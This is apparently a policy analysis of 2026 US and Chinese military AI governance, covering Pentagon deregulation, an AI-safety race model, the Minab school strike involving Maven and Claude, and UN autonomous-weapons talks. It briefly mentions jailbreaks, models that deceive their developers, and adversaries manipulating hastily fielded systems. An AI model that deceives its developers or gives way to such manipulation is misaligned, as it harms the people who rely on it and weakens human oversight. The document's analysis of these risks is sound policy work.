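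Observers disagree about whether the rules were loosened or tightened. EPIC described Memorandum 11 as a removal of guardrails. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the same memorandum, together with an executive order from the same week, as a more cautious approach after a period of fairly few restrictions on companies. Both readings have some basis because the memorandum loosened limits on the armed forces but tightened control over their suppliers, so a single measure of "deregulation" would be misleading.

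A rule change may also have less practical effect than its wording suggests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's study of how the armed services buy AI, found that security approval for new software routinely takes three to six months. That is too slow for the January strategy's target of deploying new models within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the requirements, but Courtney notes that it deals with problems one at a time, after they arise.

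Other delays occur because each service decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it trusts an AI system. Even if the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy can test it from the beginning before using it on ships' turbines. Courtney recommends a shared certification system. This would add a rule, but it could get AI to users faster than a waiver would, and developers would no longer have to satisfy three sets of testers.

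Faster approval mostly affects how soon the military can use a finished product, but it could also influence research by making military work more profitable. A start-up may run out of money while waiting two years for a decision, but if it expects an answer in a month, it can try a riskier design. This effect is probably strongest for small companies that depend on military sales and weak for those that earn most of their money elsewhere.

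Researchers could get better evidence by comparing autonomous weapons that received a waiver with similar ones that went through the full senior review, if the Pentagon published enough information. They could also check whether developers favour designs that are exempt from review, such as systems that defend bases against missiles, and whether that preference weakens after the rules change. The notices that the Pentagon must now send Congress about waivers could provide some of the data.

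### Does safety research lose out?

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. One worry about the American policy is that it will displace this work, because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce and a company that puts more of them into military products may have less left for safety. The January strategy adds to this worry because it instructs officials to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" and makes speed and use the criteria for judging projects.

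The main counterevidence is Memorandum 11's order to prioritise research on reliable and controllable AI. Crowell & Moring explain that the order covers all federal agencies, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, including basic security practices for national security uses.

Congress has also created some demand for safety work. According to Courtney, the AI security rules in the defence act for fiscal 2026 also cover data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Civilian safety researchers study many of the same problems. The armed forces have their own reasons to care, since an enemy that can fool a targeting system can make it useless.

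An instruction to prioritise research does not guarantee more of it, because agencies could comply by relabelling work they were already doing. No public figures show how much money agencies have moved into this research since the White House issued the memorandum in June.

The effect probably differs between kinds of safety research. Work on reliability, operator control and resistance to attack serves the military's interests, so it may gain. Work on when a model should refuse its user has less to offer a customer that wants fewer refusals. Research on the wider dangers of advanced AI, such as models that deceive their developers, falls in between. A military has reason to want a model that does not deceive it, but the research may take years to produce anything an officer can use.

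Military money alone is unlikely to have displaced much safety research at the largest AI companies, because little of their income comes from the Pentagon. Contract terms and the attention of senior staff could have a larger effect, but neither appears in a budget. Testing whether military work reduces safety research would require figures on the staff and computing power each company devoted to safety before and after it took on that work, and a comparison with companies that did not. Until such figures exist, there is no good evidence that military deregulation has reduced safety research or that Memorandum 11 has increased it.

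## Does rivalry between the two countries justify fewer checks on military AI?

Rivalry with China can justify dropping checks that take time and reveal few faults. It is a much weaker reason to drop the tests and target reviews that prevent accidents, because some of these take little time and a serious accident can itself set a military back. The general argument for fewer checks, which Hegseth has made most openly, needs four claims to be true:

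1. China is developing military AI quickly.
2. Falling behind China would be very costly.
3. Checks significantly delay the use of AI.
4. The accidents that checks prevent would cost less than the delay.

Someone can accept that China is a dangerous rival and still reject the conclusion that this justifies fewer checks on military AI, if the checks cause little delay or the accidents do serious harm.

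### Who accepts the four claims, and who disputes them

Trump, Hegseth and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, all describe military AI as a contest that the United States could lose. The AI Now Institute reports that a policy group chaired by Schmidt warned in 2022 that the country was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position. China is certainly trying to build military AI, but its rate of progress is less clear, since the PLA's published contracts are mostly for small experiments and its own researchers doubt that current AI is reliable.

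Being second would probably do the most harm in a war over Taiwan, where the side that found and hit the other's ships first might gain a lasting advantage. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if such a war had already begun. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The United States and Israel struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. The war shows that a military sometimes needs something other than faster strikes, though it does not show that speed would be useless against the PLA, because China is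 a much stronger opponent than Iran.

Checks are only one cause of the US military's slow adoption of AI. Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy", and the best evidence for this is Courtney's finding that security approval for new software takes three to six months. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* summarises an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, on the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The GAO criticised restrictive data rules, which supports part of Hegseth's case. But it also found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and did not track progress towards concrete goals. The services duplicated one another's projects and knew too little about what others had learned from experiments, and waiving weapons tests would not fix any of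 these problems.

Hegseth has given no figures to support his claim, made in the sentence about "imperfect alignment", that accidents do less harm than delay. Senator Ruben Gallego disputed the claim in a June letter to Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He argued that if an autonomous weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could exploit this by manipulating a hastily fielded Pentagon system to cause such an accident. The United States would need bases in Japan and the Philippines to fight China, so one accident could do it more harm than a few months' delay to a new drone.

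Officials can only decide whether rivalry justifies dropping a check by comparing the harm the check prevents with the harm its delay could cause. A missile that hits the wrong building does far less damage than losing a war, but a month of testing rarely decides a war. Officials need to estimate how much that month raises the chance of defeat and how much the test lowers the chance of an accident. Nobody has published either number for an American military AI system.

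### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how a race can lead every competitor to take risks that none of them would choose alone. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, not armies buying drones, but they wrote that the model could also apply to other technological races. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
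- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *µ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, it does not care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

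A team's score is *c* minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

If µ and *e* both equal 1 and neither of two countries knows how capable it or its rival is, a country that lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of finishing first by 0.01 divided by µ, or one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, since a victory has value only if the AI works. But the country would have won half of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005.

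If both countries start with a safety level of 0.8, the cut brings each a gain of 0.008 and a loss of 0.005, so both make it. They keep cutting until the gain falls to 0.005, which happens when the safety level, *s*, is 0.5 and the winner's AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Neither country can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

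Because both countries have cut safety equally, each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had stayed fully safe. But each country's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

For any number of teams that do not know their capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to two countries under different assumptions.

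| Situation | µ | *e* | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimping gains a great deal of speed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Skimping gains less speed | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Skimping gains little speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| A disaster is somewhat worse than losing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| A disaster is twice as costly as losing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

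The race argument therefore depends heavily on two assumptions its supporters usually make. If checks slow development only slightly, or if both countries fear a disaster sufficiently more than they fear losing, the pressure to skimp on checks disappears even though the countries are still competing. Hegseth comes close to saying that losing is worse than an accident, which would make *e* greater than 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out.

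Knowing more about a rival can make disaster more likely. With µ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each country knows its own capability, and stays there if each also knows the other's. When each country knows both capabilities, the leading country has a strong reason to cut safety if its rival is close behind.

The model fits military AI imperfectly. It has a single finish line, while armies field many systems over many years and can copy one another. A disaster in the model hurts everyone equally, but a faulty drone may hurt mainly the army that launched it, which gives that army its own reason to be careful. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum post about the model, suggested that an AI system may need some safety to work at all. This objection is strong for weapons, because a drone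 that attacks the wrong target has failed at its task.

### Do Washington and Beijing react to each other?

In the model, each side adjusts to what it expects the other to do. If China actually behaves this way, relaxing American checks would bring a brief lead at most, because the PLA would relax its own. If China sets its pace for other reasons, relaxing American checks could bring a longer lead, but keeping them would not encourage China to speed up.

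Each government portrays the other as the more dangerous competitor. In Memorandum 11, Trump accused America's rivals of neglecting human oversight. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using new technology to seek "absolute military superiority" and added that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. PLA writers have also warned about American autonomous weapons, though many Chinese authors see AI as a chance to overtake the United States.

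These statements are weak evidence of what drives policy, because a military that wants money has good reason to emphasise a foreign threat. The two militaries' purchases are better evidence. The Biden administration presented Replicator as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and the PLA has asked for software that finds American ships and submarines. Each military is clearly preparing to fight the other, although Replicator was not a response to Chinese AI.

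The evidence on checks is much thinner. The PLA does not publish its internal rules on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relaxed any of them before or after the American changes of 2026. Trump's stated reasons for Memorandum 11 were mostly domestic, and the any-lawful-use clause came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Industry lobbying is another possible explanation, and the AI Now Institute gives several examples. A photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing shows the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, also of Facebook, made a similar point in 2019. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that new competition laws would help China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The argument was also selective,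 because China was itself tightening competition rules for Alibaba and Tencent at the time and adopting new data-protection laws.

The examples the institute published in 2023 include names and dates that others can check, but they concern competition and privacy law, not weapons tests. Lobbying could also explain only part of the 2026 orders. Drone makers gain from faster approval and larger budgets, and some of their leaders now advise the Pentagon. But companies that sell general-purpose models lost the right to refuse lawful military uses, a change they are unlikely to have lobbied for.

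Bureaucratic self-interest could produce similar behaviour in both countries. A US office that runs drone programmes gains staff and money if leaders believe China is ahead, and PLA laboratories have a similar incentive to portray the United States as ahead. This motive is hard to prove because sincere officials would make much the same argument as self-interested ones.

The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the interest in autonomy. Both armies there use cheap drones in huge numbers and jam each other's radio links, so a drone that can finish its attack without a signal is valuable. Hegseth has taken Ukraine's quick design changes as a model, and Chinese officers have studied the same war. The United States and China could move towards autonomy at the same time because they learned the same lesson, without either responding to the other.

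Rivalry convincingly explains how much the two countries spend and which weapons they want, but domestic disputes better explain why the Pentagon loosened particular rules in 2026. This weakens the claim that China forced the Pentagon to loosen them, though a rule can be worth removing whatever the motive.

### Accidents with earlier automated weapons

The claim that accidents do little harm is easier to test, because militaries have used automated weapons for decades. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the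 mistake, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. About ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

A British military inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly reported that the system operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so crews needed to identify targets carefully but were using a system built for speed. Automation also helped Patriots intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles that left crews almost no time to think.

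Human control does not guarantee safety either. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

The Patriot followed rules that engineers wrote, whereas modern AI learns from examples, so the Patriot's failures are poor evidence of how often today's systems make mistakes. The crew's problem has changed less, because a crew with seconds to judge a machine's classification usually still has no independent way to check it. Yet many supervised systems of this type do not require senior review.

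### The school in Minab

The most serious recent case is the strike that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

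The school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites Amnesty International's finding that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances years before the attack. American records still listed the site as a Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never entered the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise describes an analyst's missed note and computer systems that did not share information.

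American forces planned strikes that day with the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir built under Project Maven. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and computer-vision models mark possible targets. An operator can choose a target, compare the weapons available to strike it, order the attack and watch the result. Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents and look for patterns. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it.

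The use of Maven in the campaign does not show that Maven caused this error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the military would have chosen the base in advance, from a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. At that stage, AI served mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

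Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. The account, summarised by Chennamkulath, came from officials familiar with the findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). "Reliance on AI" could mean that Maven proposed the school as a target, or only that it moved an old entry through the process so quickly that nobody rechecked it. The second explanation fits the March reports.

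The inquiry's findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so much of this rests on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | Preliminary inquiry, damage assessments, satellite images and videos | Strongly supported; Trump called an American mistake "possible" |
| American records wrongly listed the site as military | Several news reports citing officials, supported by satellite images | Strongly supported |
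| The military used Maven in the first day's strikes | Pentagon statements and CSIS | Established |
| Commanders ignored warnings that the intelligence was old | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | Alleged |
| Heavy reliance on AI contributed | Officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry | Alleged; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Maven or Claude picked out the school as a target | No public evidence | Unproven |

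The allegation about warnings matters most for the race argument. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If these accounts are correct, commanders skipped a software check that could have saved the children because they wanted to save time.

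They probably had little to gain from skipping the check. The base was a fixed site that the military had watched for years, so analysts could have checked it again long before the war or left it until the next day. A missile launcher that is about to move gives commanders a much better reason to hurry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of an attacker.

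The Minab strike is not evidence that the Pentagon's new rules cause accidents. It came seven weeks after Hegseth's January strategy, but the database error was years old, and no source has linked the commanders' decision to the strategy. People approved the target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. A senior review under Directive 3000.09 would not have caught the mistake.

Haste also caused problems in the aftermath. According to Cohen, US Central Command, which ran the war, restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from those interviews. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a significant strike. An American official replied that an independent inquiry had replaced that review, and that Central Command needed more time because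 the failures went back years.

### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI can draw the opposite lesson from Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have detected the school that officials missed. Software can compare old and new satellite images of every target on a list, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Central Command apparently agreed. After the strike, it tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) in The Yeshiva World, an American Jewish news site. Palantir has begun to market its products as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), though the company has an obvious commercial interest in doing so.

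The record so far gives little support to the hope that military AI will reduce civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. It also describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim.

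Somalia is a weak test of the Maven software. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017 and carried out more of them, which could have raised civilian deaths even without Maven. The military also keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest.

Even a more accurate system can kill more civilians if it leads to many more attacks. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but allowed ten times as many strikes, the military would hit five times as many wrong buildings. Total civilian deaths would fall only if the extra strikes shortened the war or replaced more destructive attacks.

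The features militaries request may matter more than what AI can do. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and an AI system that copies existing procedures will repeat those assumptions faster. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI can also multiply accidents, but the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the commitment. On both views, an AI system that looks for reasons not to strike is a check that could take very little time.

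### When testing speeds up adoption

Some checks may even help a military adopt AI faster, because commanders are reluctant to use a system whose failures they cannot predict. A commander can learn from test results, for example, to trust a system in open desert but not in a crowded town. Early testing also finds faults when they are easier to fix. In the race model, better test methods raise µ, because a competitor gains less by skipping tests. Memorandum 11 partly relies on the idea that checks can speed adoption. Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum's approach as treating speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates".

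Accidents can also delay a technology more than tests would have. Albergotti recalls that one serious accident ended the San Francisco robotaxi service run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. After Minab, more than 120 House Democrats and 46 Democratic senators demanded to know what part AI had played, and Central Command tightened its procedures. Neither example proves that more testing would have sped up adoption overall, and no published study compares how quickly commanders adopt well-tested and poorly tested systems.

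The argument also depends on commanders trusting these systems the right amount, and the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted theirs too much. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that the military risks "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs" and cutting short human review. The January strategy could add to that risk by tying future funding to use, and the Pentagon's smaller test office can give fewer independent warnings.

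## What have the two countries' policies done to multilateral talks on military AI?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, competitors cut safety partly because none can trust the others to maintain it. International rules could reduce that distrust, but multilateral talks have produced no binding limits on military AI. Since 2025, the United States has opposed even non-binding UN texts of a kind it used to support. China has usually abstained in votes on autonomous weapons while allowing broader discussion of military AI. Trump's policies have probably damaged voluntary agreements more than the prospects of a treaty, because the United States and Russia already resisted binding rules before 2025.

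### What each forum can produce

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The parties can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol or even the start of negotiations. The latest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

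Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a voluntary code.

All 193 member states can vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. They vote on disarmament resolutions first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding, but it can convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It did not take up military AI as a subject until 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

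The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and cover every military use of AI, including logistics and planning. Each summit ends with a non-binding text that governments may endorse.

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first of these summits. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

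### Votes and signatures, 2023–2026

The Assembly's official records for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) list every country's vote. The record for *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) gives the total, and the United Nations named the states that opposed the draft or abstained in committee. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that did so in the full Assembly the following year. A country not named as opposing or abstaining either voted for the text or did not vote. The table gives total votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

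| Date | Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration | Launched it | Did not join |
| December 2023 | Assembly on autonomous weapons, 152–4–11 | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | Assembly on autonomous weapons, 166–3–15 | For | Abstained |
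| December 2024 | Assembly on military AI, 159–2–5 | For | For or not voting (in committee) |
| December 2025 | Assembly on autonomous weapons, 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Assembly on military AI, 167–5–5 | Against | For or not voting |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| October 2026 | First Committee on autonomous weapons, 163–5–9 | Against | Not among the opponents |
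| November 2026 | CCW mandate to draft an instrument | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

The American votes on autonomous weapons are hard to compare because the resolutions grew more ambitious. The 2023 text asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views. The 2025 text urged CCW parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations". A government that disliked treaties could have supported the 2023 text and opposed the 2026 one without changing its position.

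The 2025 UN resolution on military AI resembled the one the United States had supported a year earlier, but it also set up a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's worry about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A three-day exchange of views falls far short of centralised control, so the delegation was objecting mainly to where the talks might lead.

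China's record changed earlier and in a different forum. It endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague but did not endorse the one in Seoul, which came four months before Trump returned to office. Its foreign ministry pointed instead to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

### Which weapons China would ban

In April 2018 China told CCW parties that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development or production. A Chinese position paper that month listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, and China repeated them in a 2022 paper that called weapons of this kind "unacceptable":

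- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

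The wording implies that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. The table applies that reading to four hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old anti-personnel mine with no timer | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that hunts one model of tank and obeys a recall order | Yes | Yes, unless recalled | No | No | No |
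| The same drone after jamming cuts its radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Swarm that learns in flight but obeys a recall order | Yes | Yes, unless recalled | No | No | Yes |

None of the four would count as unacceptable under China's definition, although the jammed drone is the kind of weapon that worries many governments. Critics therefore say that the definition would cover almost no real weapon. Commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop that attacks anything, including their own troops. Developers usually finish training a model before they install it in a weapon, because test results soon become obsolete if the system keeps changing. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth condition largely limits China's ban to weapons that no army could lawfully use.

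Elsa Kania described China's position in 2018 as "strategic ambiguity". China could win credit for supporting a ban while the PLA kept developing the drones and swarms it wanted. The definition may be a starting point for negotiation, since the papers describe the list as not exhaustive. But if a weapon had to meet every condition on the list to be banned, adding conditions would make the banned category even smaller.

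China's 2022 paper also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons as those that always remain under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the law of war. Read strictly, this standard is demanding enough to exclude the jammed drone, because nobody can suspend an attack by a drone they cannot reach. The drone would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China has not publicly explained what rules should apply to the many weapons in between.

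### China's case for its stance

China argues that states must agree on what they are regulating before they write binding rules. A vague ban could restrict civilian robots and software that use the same technology, or let each government exempt its own weapons. Chinese diplomats have said they could support a legally binding instrument once conditions are ripe. This argument was reasonable while CCW parties disagreed on the basic terms, but it weakened in September 2026, when the experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

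China also prefers to negotiate in the CCW because all the main military powers belong to it. A treaty that binds only states without advanced drones would achieve little, and China could fairly ask why it should accept limits that the United States rejects. But the preference is convenient, because the consensus rule lets China block any text it dislikes, and China does not have to object openly as long as Russia and the United States do.

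China also objects on grounds of fairness, saying that security rules should not become an excuse to deny technology to developing countries. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior arms-control official, again called at the United Nations for cooperation on the peaceful use of technology, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). American chip controls give China an obvious interest in this argument. They also help explain why it would distrust a Political Declaration written in Washington, even though that text does not restrict trade.

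### The CCW conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped to begin formal negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. They already had a "rolling text" of possible rules to work from, which the Netherlands, as chair of the expert group, had been revising since 2024. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who led the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year.

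The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). It also largely favoured letting each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It held up the conference on its first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

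Over the following days, delegates weakened the proposed mandate in stages. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon it proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly spell out existing law. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed states to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

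The conference adopted this weaker version on 21 November. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and the parties will decide its legal force only afterwards. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

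Both reactions are defensible. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, whereas the experts must now write the instrument itself. But any party can still block the text, its adoption or its legal force. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the decision missed that deadline.

The argument about words reflects a disagreement about whether the law of war is enough. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The United States can argue that voluntary standards are quicker to agree on and easier to update, and that a treaty would restrain only governments that obey it. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with a treaty, because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

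Most governments at the conference replied that the existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The law specifies what result a commander must achieve, but not how much a person must know about an autonomous weapon's likely targets before releasing it. Governments could use a treaty to set limits on time, area and types of target without waiting for a court to interpret the general rules. Verification would remain difficult, but that is a stronger reason to avoid relying completely on a treaty than to reject one, since countries also agree to laws of war that nobody can fully verify.

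### Did American deregulation change the outcome?

Looser Pentagon rules probably did not cause the change in American votes, because the votes came first. The United States voted against both resolutions in the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy in January 2026 and Memorandum 11 in June. The American explanation concerned global control of AI, not the Pentagon's freedom to waive tests. Klare connects it to Trump's goal of global AI dominance, which is part of the national AI agenda. That agenda and a general dislike of international regulation could have produced both the votes and the later deregulation.

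American resistance to a treaty predates Trump's return. At the previous CCW review conference, in 2021, the Biden administration opposed a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, and the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 American diplomats again accepted a CCW mandate only because it left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The five-year plan of 2026 had much the same aim but a slower approach. The larger change since 2025 is that Washington now opposes UN resolutions and summit texts that Biden's officials would probably have accepted.

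Russia's position changed even less. It voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In Geneva, its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again summarising The Guardian, also attributes the final collapse to Russia. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate even if the United States had supported one.

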